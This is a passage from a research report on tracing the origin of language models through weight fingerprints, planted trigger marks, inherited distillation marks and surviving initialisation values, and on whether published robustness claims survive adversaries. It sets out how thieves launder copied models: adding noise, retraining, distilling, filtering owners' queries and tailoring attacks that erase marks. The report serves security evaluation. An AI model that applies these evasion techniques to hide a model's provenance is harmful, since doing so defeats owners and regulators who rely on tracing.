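A statistical bias is less exposed, because the owner can ask new French questions each time and has no list that could leak. The result is harder to prove to a sceptical court, because anyone recounting the green tokens needs the key and learns the topic from the questions. After a public trial, the owner would have to rely on the host's reluctance to block the whole topic.

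### A secret kept outside the model

In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues designed their scheme to work against a thief who holds the weights, controls every reply the service sends, and may pass on to another thief any question the owner reveals in court.

In this scheme, the mark is a skill rather than a list of answers. A trusted registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to set up an encoder, a small network that turns readable text into gibberish. The owner trains the model to turn the gibberish back into the original text. The encoder never becomes part of the model, so a thief who searches the weights won't find it. For each dispute, a judge picks a new passage, encodes it and sends the result to the suspect model. If the reply is close enough to the original passage, the judge concludes that the model is a copy.

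The judge accepts inexact matches. An error-correcting code first repairs a limited amount of damage, and the score then measures how many short word sequences the reply shares with the passage.

Xiong and colleagues report that the iSeal mark lasts about as well as Instructional Fingerprinting after fine-tuning on Alpaca. In a second test, a thief who knew one question-and-answer pair trained the model to forget it. Recall of the older marks fell within the first few rounds, while iSeal's stayed at 100%. Its recall also stayed at 100% when the thief deleted, added or replaced words in the replies. Questions made with a wrong key never triggered the mark, even when the key differed in only one position. Adding the mark lowered Llama-2-7B's score on a set of language tests by three percentage points and Mistral-7B's by nine.

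The attacks in the main evaluation change the weights or the replies, but none of them filters the questions. An encoded passage is a long string of gibberish, so a filter that catches the jumbled questions of Instructional Fingerprinting would very likely catch it too. A host who controls the whole service can easily install such a filter. iSeal therefore protects the secret once a question has reached the model, but does little to help the question get past a filter.

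Its resistance to disclosure may also have a limit. The proof that a few known pairs reveal nothing useful covers only limited observations, and most of the experiments use an encoder made of two linear layers. These amount to a single matrix, and anyone with enough pairs can in principle solve for its entries. The forgetting tests used one disclosed pair. An owner who expects many disputes would want to know how many disclosures the scheme can withstand, or would have to use the more complex encoders that Xiong and colleagues suggest, which take longer to train.

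## What can still be traced after noise, retraining or distillation?

Anyone with a model's weights can add random noise to them in minutes, which leaves each weight close to its old value. Retraining the model on hundreds of billions of tokens takes thousands of hours of computing and changes the weights far more. Distillation trains a new model on the old one's outputs and copies none of its weights. The computing it takes depends on how much of the original's ability the copier wants to keep.

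### Noise

If the noise is unrelated to the weights and *r* times as large as a typical weight, the cosine similarity between the noisy copy and the original is about 1/√(1 + *r*²).

| Size of the noise compared with the weights | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.71 |
| 1,000% | 0.10 |

The first row corresponds to the change that 4-bit quantization made to Mistral-7B, and such quantization does a model little harm. Noise ten times as large as the weights would almost certainly make a model's output nonsense, but the cosine would still be 0.10, about 100 times the typical chance value for a million weights. A launderer who relied on noise alone would therefore ruin the model long before adding enough to defeat a cosine comparison.

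The Parameter Distribution Fingerprint (PDF), which compares how widely the weights spread in each layer, also tolerates noise well. Widening one layer's spread by 10% would require noise 46% as large as that layer's weights. If every layer widened by the same proportion, the curve of spread across layers would keep its shape.

This arithmetic covers detection but not the loss of ability, and no published curve seems to show both as the noise increases. The closest result is Thakur and Khoury's attack on their own signature, which reduced a small network's accuracy only slightly, but they targeted the signature instead of adding random noise. Random noise spreads over every direction the weights can move in, while a targeted change can concentrate on the few directions that the fingerprint measures. A method's tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence that it would tolerate a targeted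 change of the same size.

### Long retraining

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The further training that produced Llemma, the 7-billion-weight mathematics model, used 750 billion tokens, so it would have taken about 3.2 × 10²² operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would need roughly 25,000 hours for this at 35% of its rated speed, which comes to $50,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company could easily afford that, but the retraining takes more than a third as much computation as the original model did. Someone who steals a model to avoid the cost of training one would lose much of the saving by retraining it on this scale.

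Long retraining also may not hide a model's origin. It sharply lowered HuRef's scores, but the independence test still linked Llemma to its parent, and AWM still identified Qwen2.5-Coder. The choice of method therefore matters more than the amount of retraining, at least up to the largest amounts researchers have been able to test.

These results relate detection to the amount of training but not to lost ability, because the developers retrained their models to make them better at mathematics or code. A launderer, with a different goal, might choose training settings that move the weights further for the same money. A curve of detection against model quality for that kind of retraining would be useful, but there doesn't seem to be one.

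*SeedPrints* (2025) argues that most existing fingerprints become unreliable across large-scale pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, because they depend on features that form only after a lot of training. This need not contradict the Qwen2.5-Coder result, since that model was fully trained before its developers retrained it. If someone instead continues training from an early pretraining checkpoint, the features that most methods compare may hardly exist yet.

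*SeedPrints* proposes an alternative based on the random numbers that fill a model before training. Those numbers alone make an untrained model more likely to output some tokens than others, and this bias remains measurable throughout training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tests the same idea. Trained models kept the biases of their own starting weights, with p-values consistently below 0.01, and the biases also persisted through further training on other datasets. Two models that started from different random numbers did not become alike when trained on the same data in the same order.

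This is useful because it distinguishes shared origin from shared training data. A p-value threshold of 0.01 is still too loose for searching a large repository, since it would flag about 100 of every 10,000 unrelated models. It suits a comparison between two models already suspected to be related.

### Starting values recovered from published weights

Some of a model's starting values remain unchanged after training. In November 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue used these values to infer which chips developers had used to create their models. His Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, concludes that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

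The method relies on the way software generates random numbers. The same seed, or starting number, and the same settings always give the same sequence. A graphics chip divides the work of filling the weights among many parallel threads, and the number of threads affects where each random number ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 threads puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

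For a large set of weights, the software uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), that totals 270,336 threads on older Hopper chips, which have 132 units, and 303,104 or 311,296 on Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152. Anyone who can recover both the seed and the thread count from a model's weights knows which group of chips produced its starting values.

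Training overwrites most of a model's starting weights, but not all. A model's vocabulary usually contains tokens that never occur in the training data, and the weights for those tokens can stay exactly as they were. According to Owen, DePue reports that the other weights keep only a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values.

The noise formula shows why even a weak relationship between weights can be enough to trace a checkpoint. If training adds a change ten times as large as the starting values and unrelated to them, the cosine between the starting and final weights is about 0.10. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, chance typically produces a cosine of about 0.00024, so 0.10 is about 400 standard deviations above chance. Training may also shrink the starting values, which would weaken the trace, but they would have to shrink a lot before it disappeared.

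DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, then tried the recovered settings on weights he had kept out of the search. With so many combinations, some will match well by accident, and he estimates that the best accidental match would reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations.

He also reproduced the values on real chips. He selected 469 rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a Blackwell B300 generated 445 of them correctly to the last bit. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report, 16 of the other 24 correlated strongly with the chip's output, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. The same report says a Hopper H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3. According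 to Kasanmascheff, neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and the values no longer matched if the seed changed by one.

The method also agreed with the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had disclosed. This rules out a high error rate but not a moderate one, since a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 20 attempts. For the models that DePue checked on physical chips, the exact matches are much stronger evidence than the count of 24 out of 24.

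Specially configured AMD chips can produce the same layouts, but DePue ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using a small difference in how AMD and Nvidia chips do arithmetic. Of the 377 surviving values on which the chips disagreed, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. This method didn't settle the question for the other five models, though he considers AMD very unlikely. The starting values also can't prove that the same chips did the training, since a developer can create a model on one system and train it on another.

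No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips when Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, appeared. The report cites DePue as saying that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he didn't name them.

### From starting values to lineage

DePue set out to identify hardware, but surviving starting values can also help trace a model's lineage. Unemployment Labs reports that Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a further-trained version of it. Most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code, another Moonshot model, are from the Hopper period, but a small part matches Blackwell. An examiner could therefore find that parts of a model have different origins, which a single similarity score for the whole model would hide.

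A shared seed alone doesn't prove descent. DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the two models started on different chips with different arrangements of values. Developers often choose simple seeds such as 42. If two developers chose the same seed and used the same architecture, software and type of chip, their models could begin with identical weights without any copying. That would also undermine the independence tests of Zhu and colleagues, which assume that each developer's starting weights are random. To show copying, an examiner should look for similarity in what training added as well as in the starting weights.

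The report's main findings don't cover any attempt to erase the trace. DePue tested the method on models from developers who had disclosed their hardware, and from others who released their models before he published the method. Some of these developers may have wanted to keep their hardware secret, but none had a known reason to alter these values. The results are therefore strong evidence that the trace survives ordinary development, but they provide almost none about whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

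The exact part of the trace is probably fragile, because it is in weights that the model doesn't use and that can be changed without making the model less useful. Even ordinary quantization would destroy a bit-for-bit match, though a correlation would probably remain. The weaker trace in the trained weights may be harder to remove without damage, because the model depends on those weights, but that needs testing. DePue found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but this isn't a sign of concealment, because a developer can cause it by generating the starting values in another way.

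### Why distillation is different

The weights of a noisy or retrained copy still derive from the original's weights. A distilled model, called the student, starts from random weights or, more often, from the weights of a third model. The student is therefore not a derivative of the original, called the teacher, under Shao and colleagues' definition, and comparing the two models' weights will not reveal a link between them.

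If the copier can see the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, the student can learn to match them all. If the copier sees only text, as with most chat services, the student gets much less information about the teacher, because each position reveals only the chosen token and nothing about the alternatives.

Distillation into an existing model can take far less computation than long retraining. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a student with 7 billion weights on 200,000 questions and answers from a teacher, going through the data three times. If each pair had 500 tokens, this took about 1/2,500 of the computation used for Llemma, not counting the computation needed to generate the answers. However, the student learns only what those answers contain, and is limited by its own size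 and earlier training.

### How a mark passes from teacher to student

Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights, but it can copy a statistical mark in the teacher's text. Green-token marks, described in the section on planted marks, make some tokens more likely. Suppose a teacher would normally write "large" and "big" equally often after a certain word, and the mark makes the odds of "large" seven times higher. The teacher then writes "large" seven times out of eight. A student trained to predict this text will learn to give "large" a probability of about seven in eight after that word, even if the copier doesn't know the mark exists.

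How well this works depends on how many preceding tokens determine which tokens the mark favours. Pan and colleagues tested KGW, a green-token scheme named after its inventors, and SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, which the company uses in its Gemini chatbots. They trained Llama-7B on answers from a marked GLM-4-9B model, then had it respond to prompts unrelated to the training questions. The table gives the median p-value for samples of one million tokens.

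| Preceding tokens that determine the mark | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

If the mark doesn't depend on preceding tokens, it favours the same words everywhere, and the student easily learns the pattern. If it depends on one preceding token and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the student has 32,000 separate lists of favoured words to learn. With three preceding tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible combinations, most of which never appear in the student's training data. Pan and colleagues found that hardly any bias passed to the student after sequences that made up less than about 5 in 100,000 of those in the training data.

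An owner who wants to catch distillation should therefore choose a simple mark. Simple marks are also easier for others to work out, and Pan and colleagues found that a determined copier can remove inherited marks while keeping most of what the student has learned. They also report that marks can interfere with one another when a student learns from several marked teachers, which may well happen even when no one is trying to hide the teachers' identity.

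An inherited mark is weaker evidence than copied weights, because a model could in principle pick up a weak mark without anyone having distilled the teacher on purpose. People post chatbot answers on public websites, and other developers collect those pages as training data. The strength of the mark would give some indication of how much of the teacher's text the student had learned from, but not of how the developer obtained that text.

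### A test with a purpose-built mark

*How To Catch a Distilled Model* tests a mark designed to pass through distillation. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, the student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the text came from PG-19, a collection of old books. The researchers chose neurons in the teacher that were active between 1% and 50% of the time. They linked each neuron to 256 randomly chosen tokens, and a secret key determined which of these would become more likely and which less likely when the neuron was active. They then fine-tuned the teacher to produce these small shifts while otherwise changing as little as possible.

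To test a suspect model, the examiner gives it passages that activate a chosen neuron in the teacher and others that don't, then checks whether its probabilities for the 256 tokens differ between the two sets in the directions set by the key. The score for the real key has to stand out from the scores for 1,000 random keys. As a further check, the researchers subtracted any shifts the teacher had shown before they added the mark.

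The student that learned from the marked teacher's probabilities was the only suspect to cross the detection threshold. The result for a student that learned only from text was much weaker. Its score was 2.27 standard deviations above that of the random keys (p = 0.012), or 1.81 (p = 0.035) after the researchers subtracted the unmarked teacher's shifts. Both results would be significant at the usual 0.05 level, but neither met the researchers' stricter threshold.

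At a p-value of 0.035, about one innocent model in 29 would look at least as suspicious. That is far too many to support an accusation, and many commercial services give copiers only text. The experiment also used a teacher and student from the same family, so it doesn't show whether the mark would carry over to a student from a different family. The examiner also needs the suspect's token probabilities, which a service may not reveal.

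The p-values for simple green-token marks are tiny by comparison largely because the tests had more of the mark to detect. A green-token mark can affect every word the teacher writes, and Pan and colleagues tested a million tokens at a time. The neuron-based mark makes slight changes only in certain contexts, so a text contains much less of it for the student to learn.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more conspicuous mark. The system rewrites the step-by-step reasoning that a teacher shows to users and inserts a trigger with a matching response. A student trained on this text learns the pair, and the owner can later check for it. The paper reports detecting every student with about ten queries and no false positives. A copier who notices the odd passages can probably leave them out, as with the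 memorised questions and answers in the section on planted marks.

### Evidence from the teacher's own service

A company that runs the teacher model as a service can also look for distillation while it is happening. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. According to *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, the article gives substantial evidence, drawn from use of Anthropic's service, for the company's belief that Chinese developers of open-weight models had distilled its models.

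Account records and queries can show that someone collected a large number of answers, and perhaps who it was and which abilities they were after. They can't show which checkpoint, if any, the collector trained on those answers. An inherited mark connects a particular student model to the teacher's text, but not to a particular customer. A company with both kinds of evidence would have a much stronger case than with either alone.

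Usage records also don't help once the weights have leaked, because someone who holds the teacher's weights can generate training text on their own computers without the owner seeing any of it. Outsiders also have trouble verifying usage records, because the company making the accusation usually controls them. If the weights are published, anyone can repeat a comparison.

### Does a distilled copy count as the same model?

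The definition based on weights can seem too narrow for tracking a hazardous model. A developer might withdraw a model because it gives effective help with making a dangerous virus. If someone has already trained a student on its answers about virology, the student may offer the same help, yet comparing the two models' weights would correctly show that they are unrelated. A register that tracked only derivatives would then miss the student.

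Counting every student as the same model as its teacher would create a different problem, because learning from a hazardous teacher is neither necessary nor sufficient for being hazardous. A student trained on the teacher's answers to cooking questions may have learned nothing about viruses, and another developer might independently build a model with the same dangerous ability.

The distillation experiments support this distinction, because students acquired some of their teachers' traits and not others. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the student picked up a bias that appeared constantly but not one that depended on rare word sequences. The neuron-based mark passed clearly to students trained on the teacher's probabilities but only faintly to those trained on its text. A student can also fail to acquire much of a capable teacher's ability. Ma and colleagues report that rewriting a teacher's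 reasoning cut its students' accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 61.3%, although the teacher remained as accurate as before.

None of these experiments measured dangerous abilities, so applying their results on marks and mathematics to hazards is an inference. What passes to the student probably depends heavily on what the copier asks. A dangerous skill is more likely to pass if the training questions draw it out repeatedly. A hidden flaw that appears only after a rare phrase probably won't pass unless that phrase is in the training data. A memorised secret question probably won't pass either, because a copier has no reason to ask it.

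It makes sense, then, to keep "derived from" and "trained on the outputs of" as separate entries in any record of a model's history. Chang and colleagues' broader definition of descent, which includes formal distillation, is useful for finding students that deserve a closer look, but it can't show whether a student has the ability that made the teacher dangerous. Finding that out requires testing the student directly, which can work even if nobody can prove which model was its teacher.

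## Are published robustness claims tested against ordinary reuse or against an adversary?

Nearly every paper that proposes a way to identify models describes its method as robust. In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues objected that papers on black-box methods mostly test only "benign robustness", meaning whether the identifier still works after researchers fine-tune the marked model on a standard dataset or vary the system prompt. The researchers assume that a dishonest host can't easily remove a mark whose questions and answers are secret. They also tend to score stealth separately, but Nasery and colleagues treat poor stealth as one way of failing against an adversary, because a host who recognises an owner's questions can refuse to answer them.

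### Twelve papers and what they tried

The table below uses the papers' own evaluations to check how far this objection is fair. It covers twelve papers from 2025 and 2026, hand-picked in two groups. Seven describe a thief or attacker but looked likely to test mainly ordinary changes, so they favour the objection. The other five looked likely to contradict it because they include changes meant to hide a model's origin. Because the papers were hand-picked, the table can show what each kind of paper does but not how common each kind is.

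Six of the first seven papers plant marks in the model. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) trains a model on ordinary news texts and later checks whether a suspect model has memorized them. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with more than 300 invented stories about two families. *CTCC* (2025) makes the model give a secret reply when a user's second message contradicts the first. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) edits a small part of the weights so that ten short, natural-looking phrases each produce a set reply. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents SimPrint, which encodes the owner's identity across 192 questions with two possible answers each. *Prompt2Fingerprint* generates the weight changes for a new mark from a written description. The seventh, *AttnDiff*, instead compares attention patterns, which requires access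 to the model's internals.

Some of these seven papers share authors. Zhenhua Xu and Meng Han worked on four of them (AttnDiff, EverTracer, KinGuard and CTCC), and Prompt2Fingerprint and SimPrint share five authors. The similarities between test plans therefore partly reflect the habits of a few groups.

The last column of the table concerns each paper's main evaluation.

| Method | Adversary described | Changes tried | Any change designed to defeat this method? |
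|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt2Fingerprint* | Attackers who quantize or fine-tune | 16-bit and 8-bit quantization; fine-tuning on two public datasets | No |
| EverTracer, Xu and colleagues | An "adaptive adversary" who changes the model and filters or alters queries | Fine-tuning on three public datasets; pruning; merging; random deletion of characters from queries | No |
| *CTCC* | A thief who retrains, merges, prunes and filters | The same kinds of change as EverTracer, plus quantization | No |
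| KinGuard, Xu and colleagues | A thief who modifies the model | Fine-tuning on three public datasets; merging; random deletion; an existing probe for memorised replies | No |
| FPEdit, Wang and colleagues | Infringers who adapt or compress the model and filter odd questions | Fine-tuning on three public datasets; quantization; pruning; merging; an existing filter | No |
| SimPrint, Hong and colleagues | A thief who may know the design but not the secrets | Fine-tuning on three public datasets; merging; pruning; quantization; system prompts; reworded questions | No |
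| *AttnDiff* | A thief with the weights, including one who knows the method and some of the test prompts | Fine-tuning; pruning; merging; distillation; training aimed at the fingerprint | Yes, on one pair of models |
| Independence tests, Zhu and colleagues | Someone who alters a model to evade detection | Fine-tuning; retrained layers; changes that evade HuRef | Partly |
| GhostSpec, Wang and colleagues | Someone who disguises the weights | Ordinary derivatives; reordered neurons; rescaled attention layers | Yes, the rescaling |
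| Centered residual signatures, Thakur and Khoury | Someone who disguises the weights | Ordinary changes; reordering; rescaling; changes that lower the score directly | Yes, and the last kind succeeded |
| Statistical bias, Gloaguen and colleagues | A host who tries to remove or hide the mark | Ordinary changes; five attacks on the mark | Yes |
| iSeal, Xiong and colleagues | A thief who controls every reply and has seen a secret question | Fine-tuning; training to forget the question; edited replies | Yes |

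### When fine-tuning counts as an attack

None of the six papers on planted marks in the first group tested its method against a change designed to defeat it. Most of what they call attacks is ordinary reuse. EverTracer's "adversarial incremental tuning" is low-rank fine-tuning on ShareGPT, Dolly and Alpaca, three public collections of instructions or conversations. Wang and colleagues fine-tune FPEdit on versions of the same three collections and describe this as simulating real-world adaptation, which is more accurate because nobody chose these texts to damage a mark. *AttnDiff* similarly lists fine-tuning, pruning and merging as "common laundering operations". Thieves may well use these operations, but thousands of hobbyists also use them for ordinary reuse.

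Some tests fit neither description. Three papers randomly delete 5% or 10% of the characters in each query. No honest host would do this, but the deletion also isn't tailored to how the mark works. EverTracer recognised 49% of its texts on Llama-2-7B and 95% on Llama-3-8B after 5% deletion, while KinGuard kept its full score on every model. The papers don't report how much the deletion would annoy paying customers, whose questions would lose characters too, so it's hard to know whether a host could use it in practice.

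The KinGuard paper tests an attack that probes for memorised replies by looking for models strongly inclined to give one fixed reply. The attack exposed Instructional Fingerprinting every time and never exposed KinGuard, which doesn't use fixed replies. That is an advantage over the older scheme, but an adversary who had read the paper would try a different attack.

The abstract of *EverTracer* calls the method robust against adaptive adversaries, but the paper's limitations section says that attacks meant to erase memorised texts have not yet been studied systematically. It also leaves open whether the mark would survive MEraser, a published removal method. *CTCC* acknowledges that it reports no test against the best removal techniques.

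### Success rates that don't mean the same thing

The ordinary tests are useful, but their success rates are hard to compare. In the CTCC tests, the share of trigger conversations that produced the secret reply was 41% for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 100% for the other two models. An unrelated model should almost never give that reply, so even 41% would be strong evidence that a model came from the fingerprinted one.

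KinGuard's success rate is an AUC for telling planted stories from unrelated texts, so guessing would give 50%. Xu and colleagues measured 55% on an unmarked model and 62% on a marked Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on Dolly, a difference of only seven points. The paper's results table lists the 62% next to 0% for Instructional Fingerprinting, which makes the gap between the two methods look much larger than it is.

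A low detection rate from EverTracer can still be strong evidence. The method flags a text as remembered at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unfamiliar texts. After one marked Mistral model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the share of the owner's 100 texts that were flagged fell to 15%. An unrelated model should trigger about five flags, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. Assuming the texts behave independently, fifteen flags are more than four standard deviations above the expected five.

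SimPrint shows the opposite problem, because a perfect score can hide a narrow margin for error. Hong and colleagues verified the mark in every test they ran on altered models. The scheme divides its 192 answers into 24 blocks of eight and uses an error-correcting code that can repair up to eight wrong blocks. One wrong answer spoils a block, so nine wrong answers can make verification fail if each is in a different block. When the researchers varied how strongly they planted the mark, verification worked with 96.9% of the answers correct and failed with 90.6%. Ordinary changes evidently stay within this margin, but the 100% scores don't show by how much.

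*Prompt2Fingerprint* counts a mark as present if the similarity to the expected reply rises with a p-value below 0.05. This threshold is lenient for an accusation of theft, because chance alone can produce such a result in up to one in 20 tests.

### Researchers attacking their own methods

*AttnDiff* is the exception in the first group. The method gives a model 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and records how the model's attention shifts between the two sentences. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the procedure, has seen 12 to 48 of the pairs, and trains a derivative of a Gemma-2 model for 96 steps to weaken its reaction to those pairs.

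| Sentence pairs used for the check | Similarity to the source model |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.992 |
| Pairs the attacker had seen | 0.738 to 0.964 |
| Pairs kept back from the same set | 0.935 to 0.987 |
| A fresh set of 60 pairs | 0.988 to 0.991 |

How serious a score of 0.738 would be depends on the threshold. In a separate test on other models, a threshold of 0.90 gave no false alarms among 33 unrelated models, and the reported figures imply that 28 of 36 ordinary derivatives passed. At that threshold, the attack would have worked only when the attacker had seen 12 sentence pairs and the examiner reused the leaked pairs. If the examiner had written new pairs, the model would have been recognised every time.

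The attack was modest, though. It weakened the attention shifts in general instead of directly lowering the similarity score, and it used one pair of models and one small training budget. It worked best on the leaked pairs when there were only 12 of them, perhaps because 96 steps allow more training per pair with 12 pairs than with 48. A longer attack might therefore have been more effective. The paper states that the experiment doesn't establish robustness to unrestricted adaptive attacks.

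In the second group, researchers differed widely in how hard they tried to defeat their own methods. Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec against a rescaling they had already proved would not work as an attack, whereas Thakur and Khoury looked for an easy way to lower their own score and found one. Their paper gives a buyer or a court much more useful information than one that reports only successes, even though it looks weaker.

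### An attack by outsiders

Researchers have a reason not to attack their own methods too hard, so attacks by others are more informative. Nasery and colleagues report that tailored attacks evaded nine of ten black-box schemes almost completely, and the tenth in 65% of queries, while keeping the models useful.

Their adversary is a host who knows the published method but not the owner's random choices, and who has no other model of equal quality to use in place of the stolen one. For small models, that last assumption may favor the owner too much, because a thief can often download a free model that is about as good.

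FPEdit, one of the nine schemes, kept at least 94% of its replies after every fine-tuning run in Wang and colleagues' own tests, and at least 99% on average after quantization. Its questions had an average perplexity of 43, compared with 26 and 60 for two public sets of instructions, so a filter for strange text would rarely catch them. These results may all be correct, but a competent adversary still defeated the scheme. The nine also include Scalable Fingerprinting, which Nasery had developed with other colleagues, so it would be hard to argue that the attackers chose only rivals' work.

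The 65% figure for the tenth scheme is the share of individual queries that no longer revealed the mark. The scheme plants a statistical bias in answers on a chosen topic, the same design as Gloaguen and colleagues'. If each query has a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, an owner who asks 100 questions expects 0.1 matches from an innocent model and 35 from the disguised copy, so the owner would still recognise the copy easily. An attack that succeeds on most queries may therefore fail overall against a scheme that can combine many answers.

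Nasery and colleagues left out methods that read the weights or internal activations, such as HuRef and REEF. They also left out EverTracer, which needs the model's output probabilities. LeaFBench doesn't make up for these omissions, because its few deliberate manipulations are generic. Shao and colleagues also describe evasion as underexplored.

### Why a fixed set of tests overstates security

A fixed test covers only a few of the changes an adversary could make. Suppose a certain kind of retraining erases a mark one time in ten, depending on details such as the data and the settings. A researcher who tries one version will usually find and report that the mark survives. A launderer who can test on a spare marked copy might try 20 versions. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one erases the mark is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The researcher's result is accurate, but it doesn't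 show whether the mark would survive repeated attempts to remove it. A launderer who understands the marking method can also do better than trying versions at random.

A public test set is also weak because designers know it in advance. Five of the six papers on planted marks in the first group fine-tune on versions of the same three datasets. Designers could adjust a method until its mark survives fine-tuning on those datasets, without making the mark harder to remove by other means. Nothing in the papers suggests that anyone did this on purpose, but methods that fail the standard test are less likely to be published, which has a similar effect.

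Research on image recognition faced the same problem with adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people don't notice, but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. Many papers proposed defences and showed that they stopped the attacks known at the time, and other researchers then broke each defence with new attacks written for it. Testing a defence with attacks designed for it became the accepted standard, but even that was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences whose authors had tried to run such tests, and broke them all. They had chosen the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result isn't a failure rate for the field, but it shows that authors can attack their own work in good faith and still miss what an outsider finds.

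A launderer who doesn't have the owner's secret questions can't be sure that a mark is gone, which gives the owner an advantage that image defences lack. Someone attacking an image classifier can usually tell whether an attempt has worked by checking whether the classifier names the wrong object. Rehearsing on a spare copy reduces the launderer's uncertainty but doesn't remove it, since the owner's real mark may respond differently. The record of broken image defences is therefore a good reason to distrust fixed tests, but it doesn't mean that every identification method will fail.

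### How much of the claim holds

Papers on planted marks and other black-box methods mostly test robustness against ordinary reuse. Most also include a filter, random damage to the queries or an unusual system prompt, but they usually don't test changes chosen with knowledge of the method. Two recent papers, one by Gloaguen and colleagues and one by Xiong and colleagues, do test such changes.

The claim is less accurate for methods that compare weights. Papers on these methods often address function-preserving changes, which are rare in ordinary reuse. But few also test changes that slightly reduce a model's quality, as Thakur and Khoury did, and the evidence for some methods, such as AWM, consists of theorems and tests on ordinary derivatives.

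Nasery and colleagues did not attack KinGuard, CTCC or SimPrint, and the published tests do not show whether these would withstand such an attack. The three methods share some features with schemes that failed, which is a reason for doubt, but SimPrint was designed to tolerate wrong answers.

### The case for ordinary tests

One argument for the usual tests is that ordinary reuse is far more common than laundering. This is very likely true of public repositories, although no count includes successful laundering. A method that can't identify a model after routine fine-tuning is also of little use, however well it resists skilled launderers.

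Ordinary tests can also reveal weaknesses that targeted ones miss. Gloaguen and colleagues tried five attacks on their statistical bias and none removed it, but they did not test merging. Hong and colleagues tested twelve merges in which the marked model made up half or a fifth of the mixture, and the mark was undetectable in all of them. iSeal also failed in all twelve. If these results hold up, someone merging models could erase either mark unintentionally.

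That result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues were testing methods that compete with their own. In their tests, iSeal worked only 10% of the time on Llama-3-8B before anyone had changed the model, so their setup may not have matched the one iSeal's inventors used. CTCC also scored higher on Llama-3.2-3B when the marked model made up a fifth of the merge than when it made up half, although dilution should lower the score. Someone without a competing method should repeat the merging test.

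A second reply is that evasion may not be worthwhile for the attacker. This is sometimes true, as when evasion means turning away every French speaker or retraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, but the reply applies only to methods for which someone has shown it. In the *AttnDiff* experiment, the model got better at predicting a standard text even while the attacker was suppressing the fingerprint, with perplexity falling from 27.7 to between 22.0 and 23.7. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to about 19.8, so the attacker gave up part of the improvement but still ended with a better model by this measure. Nasery and colleagues' attacks also left the models useful.

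It's fair to ask for tests against an adversary, even though the third reply is correct that no finite number of tests can prove a method secure, because some tests are more likely than others to expose a weakness that exists. Fine-tuning on Alpaca would probably not reveal that a host can recognise the owner's questions, but a skilled attacker with a month and a copy of the paper might well notice. The limits of testing are also a good reason to describe results narrowly. EverTracer's experiments can largely support the claim "survives low-rank fine-tuning on three public datasets", but not "robust against adaptive adversaries".

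## How robust must identification be for each use?

A company that lists the models on its own servers can use methods that a competent thief would defeat, because its staff have no reason to hide where a model came from. The owner of a leaked model often needs much more robust methods. The table compares five uses.

| Use | Who holds the copy, and do they gain by hiding its origin? | What the investigator can examine | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false match | Threat model |
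|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company inventory | Staff, who don't; suppliers, who sometimes do | Downloaded files; only answers from hosted models | An unnoticed flaw or licence duty | Some staff time | Benign drift, except for suppliers |
| Tracing a flaw | Anyone who built on the flawed model; rarely | Files of public models | Users stay exposed | An unnecessary test | Benign drift |
| Licence dispute | A business that uses the model; yes | Answers at first, weights if a court orders it | Lost fees or credit | A damaged reputation, perhaps a lawsuit | Laundering |
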